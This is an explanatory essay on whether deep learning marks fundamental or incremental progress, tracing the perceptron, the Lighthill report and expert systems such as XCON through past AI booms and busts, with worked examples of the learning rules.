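# Is recent progress in deep learning fundamental or incremental? A comparison with earlier AI cycles, and what it implies for jobs and other near-term risks

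## What would make AI progress fundamental rather than incremental

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Researchers founded the field in 1956, and twice since then enthusiasm has ended in disappointment and lost funding. Since 2012 AI has been in a third upswing, much larger than the other two, and nearly all of it rests on one technique, the neural network. Observers disagree about whether this upswing reflects a real change in method or the use of known methods at a larger scale. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it is about what "fundamental" means.

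### Programs that follow rules and programs that learn

For most of the 20th century AI researchers wrote rules. To sort photographs into houses, cars, people and pets with rules, a programmer has to define a dog in terms of the brightness of individual dots, and nobody has found a good way to do that. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2024 physics award compares ordinary software to a recipe that the computer follows step by step, but some tasks are too vague to write out as steps.

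A neural network learns to do this from examples. It consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer, typically after a small extra operation such as turning negative totals into zero. Without that extra operation, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. In the photograph example, the inputs are the brightnesses of the dots, and the outputs are four scores, one for each category. The weights are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The units are also called "neurons", a term borrowed from biology, but the network only loosely resembles a brain.

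Training starts with more or less random parameters, so the first scores are useless. The computer compares them with the correct label, calculates an error, and changes the parameters a little to reduce it. It then repeats this with each photograph in a very large collection. For example, a toy network might have a single parameter, *w*, and multiply its input by *w*. With an input of 2 and *w* at 0.5, the output is 1. If the right answer is 3, the error (the square of the difference) is 4. Raising *w* to 0.6 changes the output to 1.2 and reduces the error to 3.24, so *w* should go up.

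Testing parameters one at a time like this is hopeless when there are millions of them, and a parameter in an early layer affects the output along many paths at once. Backpropagation deals with both problems. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter. Every parameter then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

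new *w* = old *w* − (step size) × (slope of the error with respect to *w*)

In the toy case the slope is −8, so a step size of 0.01 moves *w* from 0.5 to 0.58. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account of the method, called backpropagation, in 1986. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. The review article *Deep learning* credits backpropagation with finding "intricate structure in large data sets".

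The historian Thomas Haigh compares older, rule-based AI with today's neural networks in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025). In rule-based AI, people write the knowledge down as explicit statements, which anyone can read and correct. A neural network trains itself on a mass of data, and what it learns is spread across its weights. Haigh also lists things that have not changed, including the hype, the demand for the fastest computers and the loose connection to human cognition. A rule-based program improves when somebody writes better rules, but a network can improve with more examples, parameters or computing time, which is why critics can object that its progress is only a matter of scale.

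### Two winters and a third upswing

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI research, and interest in it, fall sharply after the field has failed to meet expectations. The phrase was in use by 1984. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case in which government programmes collapse, companies lose interest and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". He thought this unlikely, but much of it happened within about five years.

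*Learning to Play* (2026) and *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) tell much the same conventional story. The exact years vary between accounts, but it goes roughly as follows.

- **1956 to 1974:** Researchers found the field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Early successes and bold forecasts attract money, much of it from the US military.
- **1974 to 1980:** The first winter. Funders in Britain and the United States cut back.
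- **1980 to 1987:** A second upswing, built on expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists.
- **1987 to 1993:** The second winter. The market for expert systems collapses, and public interest takes far longer than the market to recover.
- **2012 to now:** Neural networks win contests in image recognition and spread to speech, text and much else. This time most of the money comes from private investors.

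The first of these winters is open to dispute. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Haigh shows that the main association of AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when the winter was supposedly at its worst. Membership doesn't measure funding, though, and Haigh allows that a few well-connected laboratories may have suffered. The evidence for the second winter is stronger. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, according to *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) adds that by 2010 published texts mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak.

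So anyone who wants to forecast the third upswing from the earlier ones has only two busts to go on, or one by Haigh's count. Even so, in 2016 the economist Robin Hanson argued from past booms, and *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) offers a mathematical model of investment in which each boom, and each bust, tends to be larger than the one before. The paper accepts that the historical winters had intellectual causes as well as economic ones. Forecasting from the record of similar past cases, rather than from the details of the present one, is known as taking the outside view. It works only if the present case resembles the past ones in the respects that matter.

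### Four questions

Which respects are those? One person calls progress fundamental because the idea is new, another because results shot upwards. A third has in mind a method that works on almost everything, and a fourth cares whether anybody still uses the thing once the excitement is over. These are different properties and a technology can have some without the others, so it seems better to ask about them separately:

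1. Did the method rest on an idea that the previous cycle lacked?
2. Did the results leave the earlier trend, measured in years of past progress?
3. Does one method carry over to many tasks, and keep improving with more data and computing power?
4. Did practical use outlast the enthusiasm?

Whether an idea counts as new depends largely on how finely one describes it. Every working system is new if described in enough detail, but today's systems contain nothing new if the description is as broad as "neuron nets", which Haigh notes already appeared in the funding proposal for the 1956 workshop. Naming the specific idea in question and comparing each method with the previous cycle at least makes the answer checkable.

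*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, defines departure from trend more exactly. It divides the size of an advance by the past yearly rate of progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. The group found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but it had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps are presumably less common among trends in general.

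The number depends on how one models the past trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a curve that was already bending steeply upwards. A change in the rate of progress also deserves as much attention as a jump. The first jet-propelled car produced no jump of ten years or more in the land speed record. Two that soon followed produced jumps of 12 and 13 years, but even those vanish if one fits a single straight line to all the records. Yet just after the first jet car appeared, the record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a similar pattern in superconductors, where a new class of materials mattered less for the first leap than for the faster progress that came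 with it.

A technology can also lack both and still be important, because steady progress can pass a threshold that people care about. The rating of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, yet computers overtook the strongest human players in that period.

The main weakness of the older methods was their narrowness. Haigh describes techniques that impressed on toy problems but failed on problems of practical size, and chess programs whose methods had little relevance to any other task. IBM's work on language was an exception. In the 1970s, its researchers gave up on encoding knowledge of language and instead used masses of text to estimate which word tends to follow which. By 1984 their system could transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, though a mainframe needed all night to process a sentence. Researchers then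 applied the same statistical approach to translation, and by the end of the 1990s home computers could run usable dictation software. The approach worked on more than one task and improved as data and computing power grew. It did so without a neural network, and much of the progress came during an AI winter.

Whether a technique stays in use is a separate question from whether enthusiasm for it lasts. Investors can lose their money on something that works. Haigh mentions the American railways, which transformed the country after overexcited European investors had paid for far too many of them. A technology can also stay in use under another name. The Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* reports on an event where the museum's curator Marc Weber observed that past busts made the term "AI" toxic while companies went on using the technology. Any answer for the upswing that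 began in 2012 is provisional because the enthusiasm has not ended.

### An old idea with new effects

The shipping container shows how far the answers can diverge. The historian and economist Marc Levinson recounts in *The Box That Shrank the World* that canal boats carried wooden cargo containers in the 18th century, and railways and ship lines moved steel ones from the 1920s. These saved very little, partly because dockworkers had to climb onto every box to hook it to a winch. Then in April 1956 the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 truck bodies from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. His accountants put the cost of loading at 15.8 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 on an ordinary ship. By their figures, the cost fell by a factor of about 37 in a trade whose methods had barely changed in a century.

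McLean and the firms that followed added equipment that fitted the box and later, after years of negotiation, a standard size that any port could lift. Levinson told the logistics company Flexport that these were "more incremental changes" and no single great insight. The resulting system carried most kinds of packaged goods, got cheaper as ships grew, and is still used everywhere. It is harder to say how much trade it created. In *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015) compare early with late adopters and estimate a cumulative effect on trade among the richer countries of about 1,240% after 15 years, but they advise caution about reading that as cause and effect. When they instead compare goods that fit in containers with goods that don't, the difference is 17.4%.

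Some technologies meet one test for fundamental progress and fail another. The steamship *Great Eastern* was far ahead of the trend in size but lost money for years. Penicillin was a new kind of medicine that doctors still use, but AI Impacts found no drop in American syphilis deaths equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

### Why the answer matters for risk

Many people think of AI as one more wave of automation, like the shipping container, which destroyed work on a large scale. New York and London each had more than 50,000 registered dockworkers in the early 1950s, and American port employers agreed to pay those displaced by containers only after repeated strikes (Levinson, 2017, *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time*). On this view, lost jobs look like the main near-term worry, and Haigh remarks that there is "nothing unusual about technology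 eliminating jobs". Nuclear weapons suggest a different model. By Grace's figures, explosives went from roughly half to twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight, over about a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs then reached around 4,500 times. The chief danger of nuclear weapons has nothing to do with jobs. If AI is new in a similar sense, other dangers may rank as high as job loss, although experts dispute which comes first. In 2023 hundreds of machine learning specialists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, but Haigh regards the statement as a form of hype.

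Even if recent progress is incremental, it doesn't follow that the risks are mainly to jobs, because an old idea with enough computing power behind it may still do new kinds of damage. People also worried about more than work in the second cycle, when computers were feeble by present standards. On the 1984 panel, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop named the fear of ending up out of a job, and in the same talk warned that governments could use large databases to violate people's privacy. The ten cases that follow, from 1958 to 2026, test both whether progress is incremental and whether incremental progress mainly threatens jobs.

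## The perceptron and the Lighthill report, 1958 to 1974

Neural networks were part of the first upswing in AI as well as the third. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, designed the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort pictures. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, describes the Mark I version, which had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and eight output units. Rosenblatt's team wired the sensors to the association units more or less at random, with up to 40 sensors to a unit, and did not change that wiring afterward. The machine learned only by adjusting the weights of the connections from the association units to the outputs. Each of these weights was a dial with its own electric motor, and the machine took up a whole room.

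An output unit adds up its weighted inputs and gives 1 if the total reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. During training somebody supplies the right answer, and each weight then changes by this rule:

new weight = old weight + (step size) × (right output − actual output) × (input)

The middle bracket is zero after a correct answer, so nothing changes. The same rule adjusts the threshold, with the sign reversed and an input of 1.

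For example, a unit might have two inputs with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1. If the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 1, the weighted total is 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the unit wrongly outputs 0. The first weight then rises to 0.3 and the threshold drops to 0.4. The second weight stays at 0.4 because its input was 0, so it didn't affect the total. The total is now 0.3, still below the threshold, but a second correction raises the first weight to 0.4 and lowers the threshold to 0.3, and the unit outputs 1.

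In 1960 Rosenblatt published a proof that if any setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, the perceptron's learning rule will find one after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting point. Threshold units were older, but the rule for adjusting them and the guarantee were new, so the perceptron did rest on a new idea. A few months later, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff of Stanford University published a similar rule in which the correction grows with the size of the error. Backpropagation generalises their version.

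### Promises to the press

The publicity started before the Mark I existed. In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the project, held a press event in Washington, where Rosenblatt showed a perceptron simulated on a $2 million IBM computer. The program had to tell whether a square lay on the left or the right of a field. It answered correctly 97 times in 100, and Rosenblatt said it had needed only thirty or forty examples to learn the difference. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Later models were expected to recognise people and call out their names and, after a further step that Rosenblatt admitted was difficult, to translate speech as it was spoken.

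Telling left from right was a very long way from any of this. Olazaran explains that the simulated machine compared pictures by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if the shapes were placed at random. Rosenblatt later blamed the newspapers, which he likened to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had himself written in 1959 of a machine "capable of having original ideas".

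His rivals, who worked on rule-based programs (also called symbolic AI), were no more careful. One of their leaders was Herbert Simon of what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Haigh's 2023 article in Communications of the ACM quotes his 1960 forecast that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years. Simon expected fewer scientists and executives, and more "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant). Forecasts of mass job loss therefore go back to the first AI cycle, and the methods they were based on came nowhere near causing it.

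### What a single unit cannot compute

Exclusive-or is the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 when both or neither are. Suppose that a single unit with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t* could do it. Then four things must hold:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so *t* > 0.
- With only the first input on, the output must be 1, so *a* ≥ *t*.
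- With only the second input on, the output must be 1, so *b* ≥ *t*.
- With both inputs on, the output must be 0, so *a* + *b* < *t*.

Since *a* and *b* are each at least *t*, their sum is at least 2*t*, which is more than *t* because *t* is positive. But the last condition requires the sum to be less than *t*, so no such weights exist and training cannot find them.

On a graph, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and a single unit corresponds to a straight line with the 1s on one side and the 0s on the other. For the task "both inputs on", two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 give such a line. In exclusive-or, the corners that need the same answer are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate the two pairs.

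One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. The inputs also connect directly to the output, with weights of 1. The total reaching the output is then 1 when one input is on, which exceeds the output's threshold of 0.5, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are on. Researchers knew by the early 1960s that extra units of this kind would help, but they lacked a good way to train them. Rosenblatt's rule depends on the difference between a unit's output and the right output, and nobody can say in advance what the right output is for a unit in the middle.

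Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a general theory of such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The two-input case was too easy for their purpose, because one of Rosenblatt's association units could serve as the extra unit if it happened to be wired to both inputs. So they asked how many points of a picture an association unit must be wired to as the picture grows.

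One of their test cases was parity, which means telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even. It is exclusive-or extended to many inputs. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is wired to every point in the picture. Someone who has seen 399 of 400 points still can't tell whether the total is odd or even. On the Mark I, that unit would have needed 400 wires, but it had room for only 40. They found a similar problem with connectedness, which means telling whether the lit points all belong to one object. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, each association unit would have to cover many hundreds of points.

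The theorems depend on a limit that Minsky and Papert placed on how much of the picture each association unit could take in, arguing that a unit wired to everything no longer combines local evidence. They had no theorem about learning in networks with several adjustable layers, only what Olazaran calls an intuitive judgement that the extension would prove sterile. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, concedes that people read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". He adds that more than half of it concerns things that perceptrons can do, and that even a small one can easily tell triangles from squares. Olazaran's point about overlap therefore presumably applies to the machine of 1958 and not to perceptrons in general.

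### Why researchers left neural networks

Minsky and Papert would not have minded if their book had stopped some neural network research. Papert admits to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and to annoyance that money was going into misleading attempts at practical applications. Minsky told an interviewer that he thought of the book as a sort of social service to the field.

But Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that the main groups had left by the mid-1960s, several years before the book came out. Widrow's group took its methods into signal processing, with growing success. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up its neural network machines for a mobile robot called Shakey, which planned its movements by symbolic methods. Minsky said that by that time "the perceptron project was really dead". All these groups had run into the same problem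 of being unable to train more than one layer. Rosenblatt carried on, increasingly isolated, until he died in a sailing accident in 1971.

This doesn't quite clear Minsky and Papert, who had decided on their study by about 1963. Minsky had argued publicly with Rosenblatt at conferences for years. He had also consulted for the Stanford Research Institute, and one of his students joined the group there as it changed direction. Charles Rosen, a member of that group, recalled that selling the robot project to the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) took up to two years, partly because some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

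In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that the official story, in which Minsky and Papert's 1969 book showed that neural networks had to be abandoned, was itself a product of the rise of symbolic AI. In his thesis, he goes further and finds nothing intrinsically compelling in their study. That seems too strong a criticism of the theorems, which still hold, but it is a fair one of their judgement about deeper networks, which later work overturned.

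### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation, which had attracted generous military money, suffered the first big cut in American funding. In 1964 the US government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven scientists under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to assess the field's progress. Their 1966 report was very sceptical. They recommended basic research on language, better measures of translation quality and cost, and practical aids for human translators. American funding for machine translation then dried up, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

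The sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", usually credited to committee member Anthony Oettinger, illustrate the problem the programmers faced. In a 2024 article in Communications of the ACM, Haigh remembers them from his student days. The words line up almost exactly, but "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and part of a noun in the second. Readers can tell the difference because they know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Most researchers assumed that a program would need such knowledge too, and efforts to write it all down have failed.

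### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In Britain, the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to look at AI as an outsider. He spent two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) divides the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a category between them that he called "building robots", which also included chess programs and general problem solvers. He found respectable progress in automation and brain modelling, though less than people had hoped for. He thought the work in between had failed to tie the field together.

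His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A program that plans ahead must choose among several options at each step, so the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. With *n* options at each of *r* steps, there are *n*^*r* sequences. If a game offers 30 moves at every turn, looking six moves ahead means checking 30^6, or 729 million, sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would take about 12 minutes. Looking eight moves ahead would take it more than a week, and ten moves almost 19 years. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times as fast gets only about two moves further in the same time.

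The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for ignoring most of the options. If it keeps 5 moves out of 30, six steps produce only 15,625 sequences, though the best move may be among those discarded. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but complained that people had to supply them. The best chess programs of 1972 played like experienced amateurs at an English county club, which he attributed to the human skill in the formula that scored each position, with the computer contributing only speed and reliability.

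Lighthill saw the same pattern elsewhere. Dendral, a program that works out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, did well because its designers had built detailed knowledge of chemistry into it. Programs meant to solve problems in general, he thought, always disappointed. He greatly admired Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could hold a conversation about blocks on an imaginary table, but he expected it to run into the combinatorial explosion as soon as anybody extended it to a wider world. By his account, no method from the first cycle carried over to many tasks, and he did not expect one that could do so on a large body of knowledge before 2000.

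The Council published Lighthill's review together with several replies. In one of them, Donald Michie, who had founded the oldest British group in the field, at the University of Edinburgh, argued that Lighthill's three categories left out the real subject, a theory of intelligent systems of any kind. He said robots were only test equipment for that theory, as wind tunnels are for aerodynamics. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers' work without asking for their views, even though the American effort was, by his account, at least twenty times the size of the British one.

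One of those Americans was John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of the field. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he points out that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is normally understood to be a device for reducing it. He also corrects Lighthill on chess. Programs usually blunder because they fail to examine the right line of play, so the choice of what to search matters more than the formula for scoring positions. But he calls AI "only moderately successful" and concedes that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general heuristics, and that many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how.

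McCarthy is right about the history, but researchers who knew about the obstacle still needed a way around it, and he agreed that nobody yet had a fully general way to represent knowledge in a computer. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland of the University of Sussex, replying alongside Michie, had a better answer to Lighthill. He argued that nobody could know in 1972 how far heuristics would eventually go, so the pessimism about large bodies of knowledge was "almost an act of faith". But Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill and called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a very mixed bunch of activities.

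### How deep the first winter was

According to the introduction to a later edition of the Lighthill papers, the review caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost ten years. The government ended its support in most universities, and the next attempt at a major programme came in 1982. But the review may have served more to justify the cuts than to cause them. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the Council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

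In the United States, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, mostly at MIT and Stanford. Also in 1973, Congress barred the agency from paying for research without a direct military purpose. Olazaran adds that ARPA stopped funding the robot Shakey and that funders reduced their support for robotics generally. According to the standard account, as given by the Open University, almost every branch of AI that relied on US government money suffered massive cuts. Funding figures are scarce, which helps explain why historians can still disagree about how severe the cuts were.

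Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter, and he cites other evidence besides the membership numbers of the AI researchers' association. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books throughout the 1970s, whereas its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age. He suggests that the few famous laboratories that may have suffered shaped how the field remembers the decade, because they supplied many of its keynote speakers and memoir writers. He also says it is unclear whether Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory had much effect abroad.

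The evidence fits severe funding cuts in Britain, in machine translation and at some elite American laboratories, while the field grew elsewhere, so the 1970s are a poor precedent for a general collapse. The cuts also involved hardly any commercial market, unlike the bust after 1987, because AI had produced little that anyone could sell. Some by-products of the research lasted, as programmers in other fields adopted ideas from LISP, the language McCarthy had designed for AI. Even Lighthill praised the programming languages the research had produced.

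### Which limits were permanent

A faster computer changes neither the proof that a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or nor the number of sequences an exhaustive search must try. But these are limits on particular methods. A network with a second layer can compute exclusive-or, and a program that searches selectively can skip many of the sequences, which is how computers could overtake the strongest human chess players without checking every line.

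In 1969 researchers lacked a method for training the units in the middle of a network. The output of a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a slight change in a weight usually has no effect on the error, and backpropagation has no slope to follow. Units with a smooth output remove that problem. In the 1980s researchers used them to train a small network to do exclusive-or. Training took 2,232 presentations of the possible inputs, which Papert thought slow and laborious, but a computer of 1969 could have trained such a tiny network with little difficulty.

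For anything larger, hardware and data were serious obstacles. With a motor for each weight, a perceptron with thousands of weights would have been impractically large. Winograd's program could discuss only blocks, and it ran slowly even on a big computer. Text was also hard to find. IBM's best source for its statistical work on speech was 100 million words of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. Some of what Lighthill took for a dead end only needed more computing power and data. He wrote in 1972 that recognizing handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but in 1996 a neural network trained by backpropagation went into commercial machines that read the figures on cheques.

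## Expert systems, 1980 to 1993

The second upswing in AI grew out of programs like Dendral, the chemistry program that Lighthill had treated as an exception. One of its designers, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, concluded that a program's power comes mainly from knowledge of its subject and much less from general reasoning methods. During the 1970s he and others wrote more such programs, known as expert systems, by questioning specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules.

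### How the rules work

An expert system stores its knowledge separately from the program that uses it. The knowledge base contains the rules, and a working memory contains the facts of the current case. A general program, the inference engine, searches for a rule whose conditions match the facts and carries out the rule's action. That changes the facts, so the engine searches again, and it stops when no rule matches.

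Suppose a customer orders a computer and a disk drive, and the computer's cabinet is already full. Four rules are enough to complete the order:

1. If there is a disk drive but no disk controller, add a disk controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and some cabinet has a free one, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no slot and no cabinet has a free one, add a cabinet.
4. If a disk drive has no cable and a controller is in a slot, connect the two.

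At first only rule 1 fits, so the engine adds a controller. There is no free slot for the controller, so rule 3 now fits and the engine adds a cabinet. Rule 2 then puts the controller in the new cabinet, and rule 4 connects the drive. The facts determine the sequence 1, 3, 2, 4, which the programmer never specified. If the first cabinet had had a free slot, the engine would have skipped rule 3. When several rules fit at once, a common solution is to prefer the most specific one, so that a rule about one type of controller overrides a rule about controllers in general.

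How much of this was new is debatable. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, point out that an ordinary payroll program also embodies knowledge of accounting and taxes. But it can do little except run the payroll, whereas an expert system for the same job could also work out how two more deductions would change somebody's tax. The idea was older than the boom, since Dendral dates from the first cycle, but companies started to use it in the 1980s.

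### XCON

The best-known expert system configured computers. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked a necessary part, and others contained parts that didn't work together. Digital had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program to configure orders. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who imagined the AI winter) offered to try rules instead.

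His program, first called R1 and later XCON, had to arrange the 90 or so components of a typical system. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, puts this at about 1,000 steps, with three possible paths at each step on average. That makes 3^1000 sequences, a number with 478 digits, which is the kind of combinatorial explosion Lighthill had described. XCON avoided it because its rules were detailed enough to settle each step without having to undo earlier choices. One rule about fitting a circuit board, for example, had eight conditions.

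In autumn 1979 Digital ran its 50 latest orders through the program and had six experts check the results. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and only two concerned details that Digital's own configurers normally worked out.

Regular use began in January 1980 and went less well. Between May and December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Digital had expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right before long. About a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings. Roughly two fifths were due to wrong or missing rules, or about one order in six.

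XCON did get better, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which also gives an estimate that it saved Digital $25 million a year. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen* reports that maintaining XCON eventually took 59 technical staff. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost only about $6 million a year, so if the savings estimate is anywhere near right, XCON saved Digital much more than its maintenance staff cost.

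The program doesn't seem to have destroyed many jobs at first. The employee who had configured one model of computer by hand became its "supervisor" and checked its output, and Digital set up a group of 12 people to look after it.

### Why each improvement cost more

XCON could do more only if somebody wrote more rules. The rule counts up to 1980 in this table come from John McDermott, the 1984 count from Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, and the last from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

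| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewrite removed duplication |
| December 1980 | 850 | New abilities added |
| 1984 | 2,500 | More models of computer |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules now changed every year |

The special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task. Of the 350 rules added in the second half of 1980, about 100 handled customers with unusual requirements, 100 arranged the cabinets on the customer's floor, and 100 filled gaps that the problem reports had exposed.

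The last 50 dealt with a complaint about incomplete orders. XCON added any parts missing from an order, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But when a factory received an incomplete order, its staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they couldn't use XCON's diagrams for these orders, about a fifth of the total. John McDermott learned this only when a manager mentioned it in July 1980. XCON then had to configure such orders twice, with and without the added parts.

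Rules also interfere with one another. In the example above, suppose Digital starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 still adds a separate controller, and if the cabinet is full, rule 3 adds another cabinet to hold it. The customer pays for both without needing either. So a programmer changes rule 1 to ignore the new drive. Now there may be no controller in any slot, and then rule 4 never fits and the drive stays unconnected. The engine gives no warning, because it stops whenever no rule fits, including after a success.

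A programmer can spot this quickly when there are only four rules. In 1981 John McDermott reported that adding new abilities to the program had required virtually no changes to its existing rules. But by 1987 Digital's staff had to revise half of its 6,200 rules every year, or about 60 a week, and Soloway and colleagues found the program increasingly difficult to change. Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier. Polit, who worked at Digital, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system.

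John McDermott had already seen the underlying problem when he wrote that adding rules one at a time was likely to produce a convoluted program "given our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". More computing power didn't help either, because a faster computer couldn't supply missing rules.

Only part of an expert system could be reused for a new subject. The inference engine worked with any set of rules, but rules about disk controllers are no use for diagnosing an infection, so each new subject required new rules from new specialists. Expert systems were also unreliable near the edge of their subject, where they had no common sense to make up for missing rules. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that even a program that worked might not help much. Doctors gained little from diagnostic programs because diagnosis is a small part of their job.

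### The money and how it ran out

For several years these problems didn't put off investors. Senator puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, 1988) featured IBM, American Express, Toyota and Britain's National Health Service. But some of the stories were hard to believe. *AI memories* (Software Memories) describes a United Airlines speaker who said in 1984 that a flight-pricing system was bringing in over $100 million a year. The writer assumed he had misspoken, though others took him seriously. The standard demonstration from Teknowledge, one of the best-known expert system companies, used about 40 rules to recommend a wine.

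Teknowledge and its rivals also sold "shells", which were inference engines with an empty knowledge base. Shells didn't become a lasting business because the knowledge was the expensive part of an expert system, and customers still had to supply it.

Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, computers designed to run programs in the Lisp language quickly. An early model from Symbolics, one of the main makers, cost $70,000, and perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines of all makes existed by 1988. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, and these soon did the same work for far less money. This competition could have destroyed the Lisp machine market even if every expert system had worked perfectly. Lisp Machines, Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, Symbolics did so later, and most of the makers had left the business by the early 1990s.

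Japan's government started its Fifth Generation project in 1982. It planned to develop, within ten years, computers that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions, and eventually hold conversations in ordinary language. The main project had cost more than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million, when it ended in 1992. The engineers built working parallel machines, but never a computer that could hold a conversation. There was little demand for the parallel machines because ordinary processors had improved so much.

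The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA (formerly ARPA), which spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The plans included a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. The vehicle followed test roads at low speed. In the late 1980s DARPA cut back on AI and moved more of the money into fast general-purpose computing. The initiative ended in 1993 without producing the machine intelligence it had promised.

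### The warning of 1984

Some researchers had expected trouble. In the panel discussion that McDermott and colleagues published, Roger Schank of Yale gave the most specific account of how a collapse might happen. He said big companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training beyond reading an AI book. He thought these groups would disappoint, and company presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. Schank also acknowledged his own unmet promises. When a colleague told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it all in ten years, and he told the audience that he hadn't.

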